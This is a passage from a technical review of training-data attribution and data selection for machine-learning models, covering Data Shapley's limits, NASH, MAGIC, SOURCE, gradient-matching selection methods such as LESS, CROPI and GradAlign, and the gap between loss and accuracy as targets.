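Even exact Data Shapley values for accuracy can fail to identify the best training set. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a validation set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. Owners 1 and 2 each have data from A and B, and owner 3 has data from C. A model gets a source's items right if its training data include that source.

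| | Value for A items | Value for B items | Value for C items | Value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Owner 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Owner 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

All three owners have the same value for accuracy, 1/3. But a buyer who can afford data from only two owners gets 100% accuracy with owners 1 and 3, and only 67% with owners 1 and 2. If each owner had data from a different source, all three values would still be 1/3, but every pair would give 67%. A buyer can't distinguish these cases using the values alone.

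Wang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists for any list of Shapley values and any two training sets. Without assumptions about how the score depends on the data, no rule that uses only the values can guarantee better results than guessing which set is better. The same holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. This is a worst-case result. They also prove that Shapley values select the best set if the data divide into good and bad examples and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score.

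Their experiments with logistic regression fit both results. They estimated Shapley values from 40,000 scored subsets and compared the selected data with 50,000 random selections of the same size. On clean data, the Shapley selection was at best slightly better than the average random one, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, it roughly matched or beat the best of the 50,000. Success at finding mislabelled data is therefore weak evidence that a method can choose among good examples.

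Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, propose a remedy called NASH, which keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation item. This takes no extra training, because every scored model has already answered every item. For a candidate training set M, let uᵥ(M) be the sum of its examples' values for item v. NASH looks for the set that maximises

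Σ −exp(−λ uᵥ(M)), summed over the validation items,

where λ is a positive constant. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that raises this total the most. The curve flattens as uᵥ grows, so more help on an item that is already well covered counts for little.

In the example with three owners, owners 1 and 2 have sums of 1, 1 and 0 for the three sources, while owners 1 and 3 have ½, ½ and 1. Both sets of sums add up to 2, but with λ = 2 the NASH totals are −1.27 and −0.87, so NASH correctly ranks owners 1 and 3 higher. It does so for any positive λ.

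The argument for keeping items separate is that a training example usually either helps or hurts on a given item, regardless of the other training data. Tian and colleagues prove that if this always holds, whether the sum of values exceeds some threshold predicts with high probability whether the model gets the item right. The assumption was rarely violated in their data.

The experiments tested NASH on logistic regression and on fine-tuning BERT and Llama-2-7B for text classification. NASH beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every size tested, including on clean data, where Shapley selection was sometimes worse than random. The reported scores are validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to raise, so gains on new test items could be smaller. Still, the results suggest that the main weakness of Shapley selection is that it adds up values over items, not that it targets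 accuracy.

### The scale of these experiments

Direct retraining has been practical mainly for small classifiers. Each CIFAR-10 model of Ilyas and colleagues took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so 300,000 of them took about 1,400 GPU-hours. For the language models, Tian and colleagues computed the values with a faster approximation instead of fine-tuning thousands of models. None of these experiments used the pass rate of generated programs, a judge's score or a reward as the target.

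The method can use such metrics, but they add to the work. If one fine-tuning run takes a GPU-hour, 4,000 runs take 4,000 GPU-hours, and scoring each model on 500 prompts means generating and judging two million answers. Valuing a few large groups of data takes less compute. With 20 data sources, each included in a random half of the runs, and a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, 100 runs would measure each source's effect on the metric with a standard error of about 0.1 points. This would require a regression on all 20 sources, so that the effects of the other sources don't add to the noise. The regression would estimate a source's average effect in mixtures of about ten sources, which may differ from the effect of removing it from the full set.

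## Retraining tests of attributions computed on loss

For larger models, researchers usually compute attributions on loss or margin and retrain only to check them. Some checks compare the attributions with the retrained models' loss, and others with a metric such as accuracy. Only the second comparison can show whether loss was a good surrogate for the metric.

An attribution computed on loss can fail to predict a change in accuracy for three reasons. The surrogate may be wrong, so that data that lower the loss don't raise accuracy. The method may approximate training poorly, so that it mispredicts even the loss. Or retraining noise may hide an effect that the method predicted correctly. If the relationships are roughly linear and the three errors are unrelated, their effects multiply:

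correlation between predicted improvement in loss and observed gain in accuracy = a × s × r.

Here a is the correlation between the predicted improvement in loss and the true improvement, averaged over seeds. The factor s is the correlation between the true average changes in loss and in accuracy, and r is the correlation between the true average change in accuracy and the observed change.

With r = 0.7, a final correlation of 0.34 could come from a = 0.98 and s = 0.5, or from a = 0.5 and s = 0.98. The first case requires a better surrogate, and the second requires a better approximation of training. A linear datamodeling score (LDS) on loss measures a, reduced by any noise in the retrained losses, but does not measure s.

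### Loss predicted and loss checked

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, was close to perfect on the first factor. It starts from the gradient of the measurement at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps, adding up each example's contribution at every step. It therefore needs a differentiable measurement. The starting gradient could come from a score-function estimate, but Ilyas and Engstrom used loss in all three experiments.

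The researchers removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the same seed and data order. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the new method's LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. The test questions for Gemma-2B came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam normally scored by accuracy, but the researchers predicted the loss on each question.

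MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of training data removed grew from 1% to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. Attributing one measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, but the total loss on a test set counts as one measurement, so it needs only one such calculation.

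SOURCE, from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, needs only a few saved checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. Consider a direction in parameter space with curvature σ, and a segment of K steps with learning rate η. An example's gradient in that direction is multiplied by

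(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ.

Where the curvature is high, this factor is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. Where it is low, the factor is close to ηK, because training was too short to move the parameters further. If ηK is 10 and σ is 0.01, for example, the factor is 9.5, while the influence function would use 100. Each later segment multiplies the effect by its own exp(−ηKσ), so the effect of early training gradually fades in high-curvature directions.

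Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on margins for classification and on absolute error for regression. They drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained at least five models on each. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was largest for models that had stopped training early or had trained on one dataset and then another, where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. Averaging over several runs reduces the noise.

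### How approximation errors build up

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied why *a* falls short of 1 for methods that follow the training steps. For ground truth, they left one example out of one update, ran the rest of training unchanged, and measured the change in validation loss. They divided the error into a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximations in the formula, and small hardware effects such as rounding. This classification doesn't include error from a wrong surrogate, because the target and the ground truth are both loss.

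The biggest mismatch was in the optimiser, because most formulas assume plain gradient descent (SGD) but most language models are trained with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, so an example continues to affect the size and direction of updates after the step that used it. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes these effects. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in loss for models trained with AdamW.

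| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

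Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each update as linear. This error is larger at high learning rates and accumulates over the rest of training. The AdamW formula ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch was used just before training ended, at all three learning rates tested on digits.

Deng and colleagues also used the formulas to choose training examples for digit classifiers during training. The AdamW formula led to lower error rates than the SGD formula, so in this case a better approximation of loss improved the metric. Looking further ahead helped only up to 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

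Someone who has only a finished model can't retrain it from scratch, so they need another ground truth. Wei and colleagues propose training the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without the example, and averaging the difference in the measurement over many seeds. Subtracting the run on all the data removes the effect of further training, and averaging reduces the noise. They found that simple gradient products matched this standard well at first but less well with more training. Influence functions were more stable, but never as accurate as gradient products at their best.

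### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

Lee and colleagues ran checks on both loss and exact match. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic data had four types: worked examples, primitive facts (single sums and products), procedures in words, and code traces. Training included problems that multiply and then add, while the 200 test problems add and then multiply, as in "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3". Models trained without arithmetic solved none of the test problems.

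MAGIC failed on a full run of the smaller model. The gradient it carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and even the lower rate multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each value came from 12 subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation.

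Lee and colleagues then attributed the loss over short windows. For the larger model, they resumed training for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, and repeated each window 48 times with a random 1% of its data removed. The seed and data order stayed the same. The table gives the loss without removals and, as a percentage of that loss, the standard deviation of the changes in loss after the removals.

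| Window | Problems solved at the start | Loss | Spread of loss changes | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.08% | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.22% | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 1.1% | 0.99 |

Before the skill appeared, MAGIC therefore ranked loss changes of less than 0.1% almost perfectly. Exact match changed by at most 7 problems out of 200 within the windows checked, so these windows give almost no information about s.

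Attributions were less reliable over longer windows. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. A simple gradient product at the starting checkpoint had an LDS near zero even over short windows. It still tended to rate arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, so a ranking can look plausible without being accurate.

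### Deleting whole families of data

To measure effects on exact match, Lee and colleagues removed much more data and trained for much longer. They started from the checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of training text, and trained on the rest for eight epochs (passes through the data). Each deletion removed either a whole arithmetic family or a quarter of the web text. They used three seeds for each deletion and for a control that removed random blocks.

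The last two columns of the table come from the 100-step window that started at the same checkpoint. They divide each family's share of the most helpful 5% and most harmful 5% of blocks by its share of the data, so chance would give 1.

| Removed | Problems solved, average | Range over seeds | Presence in the helpful 5% | Presence in the harmful 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
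| Primitive facts | 126 | 119–133 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Code traces | 139 | 137–141 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Procedures in words | 144 | 142–146 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Random blocks | 148 | 143–155 | – | – |
| Web text | 163 | 161–165 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order by number of blocks in the helpful 5% and by how much their removal hurt exact match. Two rankings of four families would agree completely by chance one time in 24, so this is some evidence that the loss scores identified data that mattered for exact match.

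However, the families rank in the same order in the harmful column. Worked examples and primitive facts contained many blocks with large effects on loss in either direction, which mostly cancelled out. The usual prediction for removing a family is the sum of its blocks' scores. Average family scores were small and changed sign between windows, so this sum would not have predicted a fall from 148 problems to zero. The order of the families matches the strength of their effects on loss, but it was the deletion experiment that showed the direction of the effect on exact match.

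The window tests remove small random sets of data over 100 steps of one run, while the deletion tests remove an entire kind of data over eight epochs and several seeds. Together they suggest that data with strong short-term effects on loss can be important for learning a skill. They don't test whether an individual block's attribution score, computed on loss, predicts its effect on exact match.

Format could also explain the result for worked examples, which were the only family written in the format of the test. The models were very sensitive to format. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, they solved up to 99% in symbols or a familiar wording and at most 2% in ordinary English. Removing worked examples may therefore have deprived the model of the answer format more than of arithmetic. Primitive facts don't share the test's format, so the effect of removing them is more informative,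 but it is also less certain. The drop of 22 problems has a p-value of 0.015, which would not be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. In the smaller model, the drop was only 9 problems, which was indistinguishable from noise with three seeds.

The share of arithmetic also changed, and was 50% after random removal, 43% after removing an arithmetic family and 57% after removing web text. The higher share could explain the gain of 15 problems from removing web text. The lower share probably doesn't explain the result for primitive facts, because removing procedures in words reduced the share by the same amount and led to a loss of only 4 problems.

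Attribution within a window also leaves out all the data the model saw earlier. Lee and colleagues pretrained one smaller model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code then solved 130 problems, while the other solved 26. Attribution within windows of both arithmetic phases had an LDS above 0.99, but it could not have assigned any credit to the code.

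There is little evidence on how these results depend on model size or random seed. Both models are tiny by current standards, and all four main windows of the larger model branch from one training run. Rankings of individual blocks hardly agreed between seeds, so the results for families are a better guide to what to expect from another run.

### Counting predictions that change

Bae and colleagues also tested whether removing influential training examples caused misclassifications. For each classification task, they chose 100 test examples that all five models trained on the full data had classified correctly. For each test example, they removed the training examples with the largest positive influence on its margin, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the new models misclassified it on average. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing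 those chosen by TRAK, TracIn or influence functions. The differences were again larger for models trained in stages or stopped early.

This is good evidence that approximating margins better also helps find the training data behind a correct answer. Together with the similar experiment on datamodels, it suggests that the margin is a sound surrogate for single classifications, which seems consistent with theory. But the test removed a separate set of training data for each item and counted only changes from right to wrong, so it doesn't measure effects on accuracy over a whole test set. It also left out items that models trained with some seeds got wrong, which are the easiest to flip.

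### Refusals after reweighting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests a larger gap between surrogate and metric. It computes influence on the average log-likelihood of reference responses to 300 questions, most of which have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The metric is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer. For four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the paper selects the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most positive influence and the 2.5% with the most negative. It then retrains the models with one group at a time deleted or given double weight.

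Neither change reliably moved recall in the predicted direction or outperformed the same change applied to random examples. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. All the runs for a model used the same data order, so reshuffling can't explain the differences between them.

A second experiment measured influence on a 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of unsafe requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841. To rewrite examples, the experimenters kept each selected prompt but replaced its response with either a refusal or a compliant answer.

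| Change | Positive influence | Negative influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Three of the four influence-guided changes to example weights moved the score in the wrong direction. The fourth, deleting examples with positive influence, lowered the score as predicted, but deleting random examples lowered it more. All these differences are small and could be noise.

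Rewriting had much larger effects. On HarmBench, rewriting the responses in the selected examples to comply lowered the score more than doing the same to random examples. But on another set of harmful prompts, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting those with positive influence. The advantage over random selection was more consistent in the experiments on abstention. The influence scores therefore seem to identify examples related to the behaviour, even when they don't predict the effect of deleting them. The influence formula doesn't predict the effect of rewriting, because a new response has a different gradient.

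Reweighting could have failed because the attributions were inaccurate or because log-likelihood was the wrong surrogate. The experiments used EK-FAC, which predicted loss no better than chance in Ilyas and Engstrom's Gemma-2B experiment. With accuracy that low, even a perfect surrogate would look useless. However, a model can also become more likely to write the reference refusals without refusing more often. Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether the log-likelihood of the reference responses changed as predicted in the same retrained models.

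### Measuring the three errors separately

An ordinary LDS test trains enough models to estimate all three factors, provided that each subset has several seeds. The experimenter records each model's total loss and accuracy on the test set, then averages both over each subset's seeds. Comparing predicted loss with retrained loss gives a, comparing retrained loss with retrained accuracy gives s, and comparing accuracy between two separate groups of seeds gives r.

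Noise in the accuracy measurements lowers these correlations. The standard correction is to divide by the correlation between the measured and true average accuracies. If the average accuracies from two equal groups of seeds have a correlation of 0.49, each group's averages have a correlation of √0.49 = 0.7 with the true averages. In the example at the start of this section, the corrected correlation is 0.34 / 0.7 = 0.49, which is the correlation attribution on loss would have without this noise. If a is 0.98, s must be about 0.5.

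The losses and accuracies used to estimate s should come from different seeds. A seed that happens to lower loss tends to raise accuracy too, so using the same seeds for both would make loss look like a better surrogate for accuracy than it is. The estimate of s must then be corrected for noise in both averages. Bae and colleagues trained at least 500 models per task for their LDS tests, so they could have made this comparison without more training by also measuring those models' test-set accuracy.

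## Data-selection trials in language models

Another way to test attributions is to choose training data with them. Researchers score every example in a large pool, train a model on the top few percent, and compare its benchmark results with those of a model trained on other data. This takes far fewer training runs than an LDS test, so it is practical for language models with billions of parameters. The comparison uses the metric itself, even if the attribution scores were computed from loss.

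### Matching gradients of the validation loss

*LESS* set the pattern for much of the later work. It picks fine-tuning data for one target task from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with responses, using only a few solved examples of the task for validation. The procedure is a variant of TracIn:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each.
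2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that the Adam optimiser would make for each example in the pool, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
3. Compute the average loss gradient on the validation examples of each subtask, and compress it in the same way.
4. Score each training example by the cosine similarity between its update and the validation gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over checkpoints. A positive score means that the example should lower the validation loss.
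5. Take each example's highest score on any subtask, and train on the top 5%.

Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the gradients, which matters because the loss averages over a response's tokens and so gives long responses smaller gradients. With plain dot products of gradients, the examples chosen for TydiQA, a test of question answering in nine languages, were on average a fifth as long as the pool's typical example, and training on them was no better than training on random examples.

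The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B on TydiQA, MMLU and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. BM25 is a search method that matches words.

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 46.4 | 38.3 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by gradient matching | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| All | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Gradient matching beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points, and the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.7 points for either method. Loss was therefore a useful surrogate for accuracy here, at least for selecting a good 5% of the data.

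Approximating training more closely also improved the results, with loss still as the target. When the gradients came from the original model without the initial fine-tuning, average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 46.2, against 46.0 for random selection. It rose to 49.3 when the initial fine-tuning used the usual 5% of the pool, and to 50.5 when it used the whole pool. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) selects from the same four datasets by gradient descent on the choice of data, again to minimise loss on examples of the task. It reports better results than *LESS* on both MMLU and BBH. Some improvement was therefore possible by changing the attribution method while keeping loss as the surrogate.

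*LESS* still lists the gap between loss and accuracy as a limitation, which it attributes to the long generated answers that many instruction-tuning tasks require. Loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference answer given the correct text before it, but a model generating its own answer has to continue from any mistakes it has made.

### Replacing the validation loss

NICE, a method by Wang and colleagues, targets the metric instead of the validation loss. It replaces the validation loss gradient with a score-function estimate of the metric's gradient. Training examples keep their ordinary loss gradients because instruction tuning uses fixed responses.

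This also removes the need for reference answers if the scorer doesn't use them. If a company has 100 typical customer questions but no reference answers, someone would have to write 100 answers to use loss. With a reward model, the company can sample several answers to each question, score them, and compute the validation gradient from the answers and their scores.

Wang and colleagues report that, in a range of settings, their method selected better training data than existing methods based on next-token loss. Models trained on the selected subsets often did better than models trained on the full dataset. These results are the most direct evidence from selection trials that the choice of target matters. A score-function estimate is usually noisier than a loss gradient, so if the methods are otherwise alike, better results from targeting the metric mean that the benefit of doing so outweighed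 the extra noise.

If the competing methods also differ in other ways, such as the attribution formula, the validation prompts or the treatment of long responses, those differences may account for some of the gain credited to the target. If the same reward model is used to select the data and to score the trained models, data that exploit its biases will look helpful in both steps. Scoring the trained models with a different judge or human raters would be a stronger test.

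*ROSE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach between the two. It replaces the validation loss with a pairwise preference loss on a small validation set and selects 5% of the training data. *ProDS* also uses a preference loss, and scores training examples against both the preferred and the rejected responses. It reports better results than earlier methods, including task-specific ones.

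| Validation target | Needed for each validation prompt | New samples from the model | What the gradient raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A reference answer | No | Probability of that answer |
| Preference loss | A preferred and a rejected response | No | Preference for one given response over the other |
| Score-function estimate | A scorer | Yes | Expected score of the model's own answers |

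A preference loss avoids the noise of repeated sampling, and should work best when the model's own mistakes resemble the rejected responses.

Loss can guide data selection even when the model doing the selecting never answers correctly. *LESS* used Pythia-14M, which scored zero on TydiQA, to choose data for larger models. This data raised Pythia-12B's score to 17.7, compared with 14.9 for random data, but did not help Pythia-6.9B. These runs used one seed, so they are weak evidence. Data chosen by Pythia-1B, which could answer some of the questions, raised Pythia-12B's score to 32.6.

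### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many developers now train models on maths problems by sampling answers, checking them, and reinforcing the correct ones. With no fixed responses to learn from, both sides of the attribution need a score-function estimate. If J(s) is the expected score on training problem s and J(v) that on validation problem v, TracIn's term for one training step of size η becomes

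η ∇J(v) · ∇J(s).

A positive product indicates that a training problem is helpful. Training and validation now use the same kind of objective, which removes most of the mismatch between loss and pass rate. These trials therefore test whether sampled gradients can guide data selection, but not whether loss would have worked equally well.

CROPI, by Zhu and colleagues, reduces the sampling by estimating gradients from answers the original model generated before training, with importance weights to correct for later changes in the model. It divides training into phases, re-scores the pool of 47,000 maths problems at the start of each phase, and trains on the top 10%. The validation set includes up to 100 problems from each target benchmark, and the reported scores exclude those problems.

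CROPI combines several validation sets by ranking the training problems separately for each set and summing the reciprocals of the ranks. A problem ranked first for one set and 1,000th for another scores 1.001, while a problem ranked tenth for both scores 0.2. The rule therefore favours problems that rank at the top for one benchmark over those that rank fairly high for all of them.

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its two target benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). The average was 64.24 before training.

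| Training data | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 68.04 | 69.42 |
| Random 10%, chosen again in each phase | 67.29 | 68.04 |
| 10% with pass rates nearest 50%, chosen once | 68.31 | 69.07 |
| 10% that the model sometimes solves, chosen once | 68.35 | 69.26 |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.56 | 68.70 |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen again in each phase | 69.49 | 70.26 |

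The random selection in the second row follows the same schedule as CROPI, so the gap of 2.2 points after 1,000 steps is the best measure of what the influence scores add. But much of this gain may come from excluding problems that the model always or never solves. A simple filter that excludes those problems beat the random selection by 1.2 points, even though it chose its data only once.

Selection had to be repeated in each phase. Using influence scores only at the start gave a worse result after 1,000 steps than training on all the problems. The most useful problems change as the model learns, which would explain this. With MATH as the validation set, the original model solved about 75% of the 100 problems ranked highest at the start of training, but only about 53% of those ranked highest later. The model in training solved up to 87% of the later ones.

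Zhu and colleagues report that CROPI reached a given accuracy in 2.66 times fewer steps than training on all the data. The speed-up was about 2.16 times after counting the time spent computing and comparing gradients. CROPI also needs extra compute to sample answers for the whole pool at the start, which training on all the data doesn't require.

CROPI's gain in accuracy was small compared with its speed-up. After 24 hours of training, its accuracy was 69.91, against 69.34 for training on all the data. The best accuracies within 2,000 steps were 71.05 and 70.17. Learning curves are nearly flat at this stage, so a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in training time. After 1,000 steps, CROPI's whole advantage on the target benchmarks came from GSM8K, where it was 2.1 points ahead. On MATH it was 0.4 points behind. By the end of training, its gains on the target benchmarks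 were also about one point for a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 1.5 billion. All these figures are moving averages over five evaluations, which smooth out fluctuations within a run but not differences between seeds.

### Fresh samples and harder pools

*GradAlign* samples new answers instead of reusing old ones, because a model may develop behaviour during training that hardly appears in its early answers. Every ten training steps, it re-estimates the validation gradient, scores a new batch of candidate problems by cosine similarity, and usually keeps a quarter of them. This requires extra compute, estimated at about 65% of what the training updates use.

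It compares this method with three others. One selects at random, another takes the problems with pass rates nearest 50%, and the third, LearnAlign, looks for training problems whose gradients resemble one another and uses no validation set. There were three kinds of pool:

- Maths problems, half of which gave random rewards regardless of the answer. The tests were the maths competitions AMC and AIME.
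- A mixture in which only 12% of the problems were from Countdown, a number puzzle used as the test. Each method selected 5% of the candidates.
- A large collection of problems from the web, many of them too easy to be useful. The tests covered maths and science.

| Pool | Gradient matching | Random | Pass rate nearest 50% | LearnAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half random rewards | 44.4 | 37.2 | 15.2 | 39.1 |
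| Mostly other tasks | 34.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 28.2 |
| Web problems | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

Selecting problems with pass rates near 50% worked very badly in the first pool, because a problem rewarded at random half the time has the same pass rate as one of medium difficulty. At the start of training, 82% of the problems selected this way had random rewards, compared with 18% of those selected by gradient matching. In the second pool, 93% of the problems first selected by gradient matching were Countdown puzzles. As few as 10 validation puzzles were enough to reach an accuracy of 32.7.

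The gain over random selection was smallest for web problems, which are probably closest to what a developer would face. That gain averaged 2.1 points, ranging from 0.2 on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, to 4.2 on AMC problems. *GradAlign* argues that more training on random problems would not have closed the gap, because accuracy with random selection began to fall after 120 steps.

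Like CROPI, *GradAlign* divides the adjusted scores of each problem's answers by their standard deviation, which changes how much each problem counts. The paper proves that, for pass-or-fail scores, this division doesn't change the expected direction of each problem's gradient.

With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation can change the gradient's direction. *GradAlign* gives an example in which a model is equally likely to give each of three answers, which score 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient of the expected score with respect to the answers' logits is proportional to (−4, −1, 5), so lowering the middle answer's logit would raise the expected score. With two samples at a time, the division removes the size of the score difference and keeps only which answer scored higher. The gradient becomes proportional to (−2, 0, 2), and training data that only lower the middle answer's logit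 get no credit. Attribution for a judge's marks on a scale from 1 to 10 should therefore subtract a baseline but leave out this division.

### A good selection from a poor ranking

A trial that trains only on the top-ranked 5% of examples doesn't test the ranking of the other 95%, because reordering them would produce the same trained model. Within the top 5%, the trial measures only the examples' combined effect, so it can't show which of them helped.

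A very inaccurate ranking can also produce a good selection. Suppose an example's score has a correlation of 0.3 with its true helpfulness, and both are normally distributed. The ranking puts two random examples in the right order only about 60% of the time. But the top 5% score 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on average, so their true helpfulness averages 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.62 standard deviations above that of a random selection. That may be enough for a clear gain on a benchmark if the pool varies a lot in quality.

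The scores in these trials may well be that noisy. *GradAlign* scored the same problems twice with separate samples, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Most of its selection trials used only 16 answers per problem. The gains are evidence that the scores contain information about which problems help, but someone investigating why a model fails a particular test would need much more reliable scores.

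Some pools also make the choice easy. Problems with random rewards have an expected gradient of zero, so their estimated gradients point in random directions. Almost any reasonable validation gradient, including the gradient of a loss, could distinguish them from the others. A developer who wanted Countdown puzzles could have selected them by source, without using gradients. As with mislabelled examples in the Data Shapley experiments, success at such sorting doesn't imply success at choosing among good examples.

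### Format and diversity

Selected examples may help because they teach the format of the test. For MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, *LESS* selected examples that averaged about a seventh of the pool's typical length. For TydiQA, it selected more heavily from a collection with many questions about a given passage, the format of that test.

Fine-tuning on the selected data lowered the MMLU scores of stronger models. Llama-2-13B fell from 55.3 to 54.0 after training on the selected 5%, and Mistral-7B fell from 62.4 to 61.8. Random data lowered their scores further, to 53.4 and 60.0. A suitable format might explain why the selected data did less damage.

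Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *LESS* found no consistent relationship between how much data a method took from one of the four source datasets and how well the trained model did. In one case, where the validation example was a Bengali question about a passage, word matching chose a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, while gradient matching chose an English question about a passage. Still, task type and format are hard to separate, so a useful control would be random examples with the same format and length as the selected ones.

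Diversity can also affect the result. Near copies of a good example all get high scores, so a method that spreads its choices over many subtasks may beat another whose scores are equally accurate. Lack of variety can also do harm. *GradAlign* found that training directly on the validation problems gave higher accuracy on those problems than training on selected data, but lower accuracy on other competitions.

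### Changing only the target

Few trials change only the target. The random control for CROPI changes only the ranking, and the experiments with the initial fine-tuning in *LESS* change only the quality of the gradients. Comparisons between published methods often change several things at once. *Take the essence and discard the dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a review of data selection for fine-tuning, finds that differences in experimental settings make systematic comparison difficult. For example, CROPI and *GradAlign* were tested with different data pools, shares of selected data and baselines, so their results don't show whether fresh samples are worth the extra compute.

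A better-controlled trial would select data twice from the same pool, once with the gradient of validation loss and once with a score-function estimate of the metric's gradient. The model, validation prompts, attribution formula and number of selected examples would stay the same. Since the score-function estimate depends on sampling, the trial should also repeat that selection with more samples to check whether noise is making it worse.

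The researchers would then train with several seeds on each selection and record both loss and the metric. If selecting for loss gave the lower loss and selecting for pass rate gave the higher pass rate, both methods would have achieved their aims, and the problem would be the use of loss as a surrogate for pass rate. If the two selections gave similar pass rates, loss would have been good enough for that task. Also training on examples from the middle and bottom of each ranking would test more of the ranking than its top few percent.

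## Trials with robots and reinforcement-learning agents

A robot completes a task through a long sequence of its own actions, so a low loss on single actions doesn't guarantee success. But it's easy to tell whether the robot succeeded, so researchers can attribute success itself to the training data, then test the attribution by retraining the robot and watching it try again.

### Why imitation loss and task success come apart

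In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, and a network called the policy learns to predict the demonstrated action in each situation. The imitation loss measures the policy's errors in the demonstrated situations. Once the policy controls the robot, each action affects the next situation. A small error can move the gripper somewhere no demonstration covers, where the policy is more likely to make another error. If the chance of such an error is 1% per step, the policy completes 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time.

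Loss also weights every step equally, although some matter far more than others. Suppose a task has 95 easy steps, where errors do no lasting harm, and 5 delicate steps, where any error ruins the attempt. One batch of demonstrations would cut the error rate on the easy steps from 4% to 2%, which lowers the average error rate by 1.9 points but leaves the success rate at 59%. Another would cut the error rate on the delicate steps from 10% to 2%, which lowers the average by only 0.4 points but raises the success rate to 90%.

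Demonstrations may also show two strategies that worked for the demonstrator. A policy can imitate both well and still fail if it tends to use the one that doesn't work in the conditions where the robot is deployed. Its loss in those conditions is usually unknown, because nobody has recorded the right actions for the situations the robot reaches.

### Weighting rollouts by their outcome

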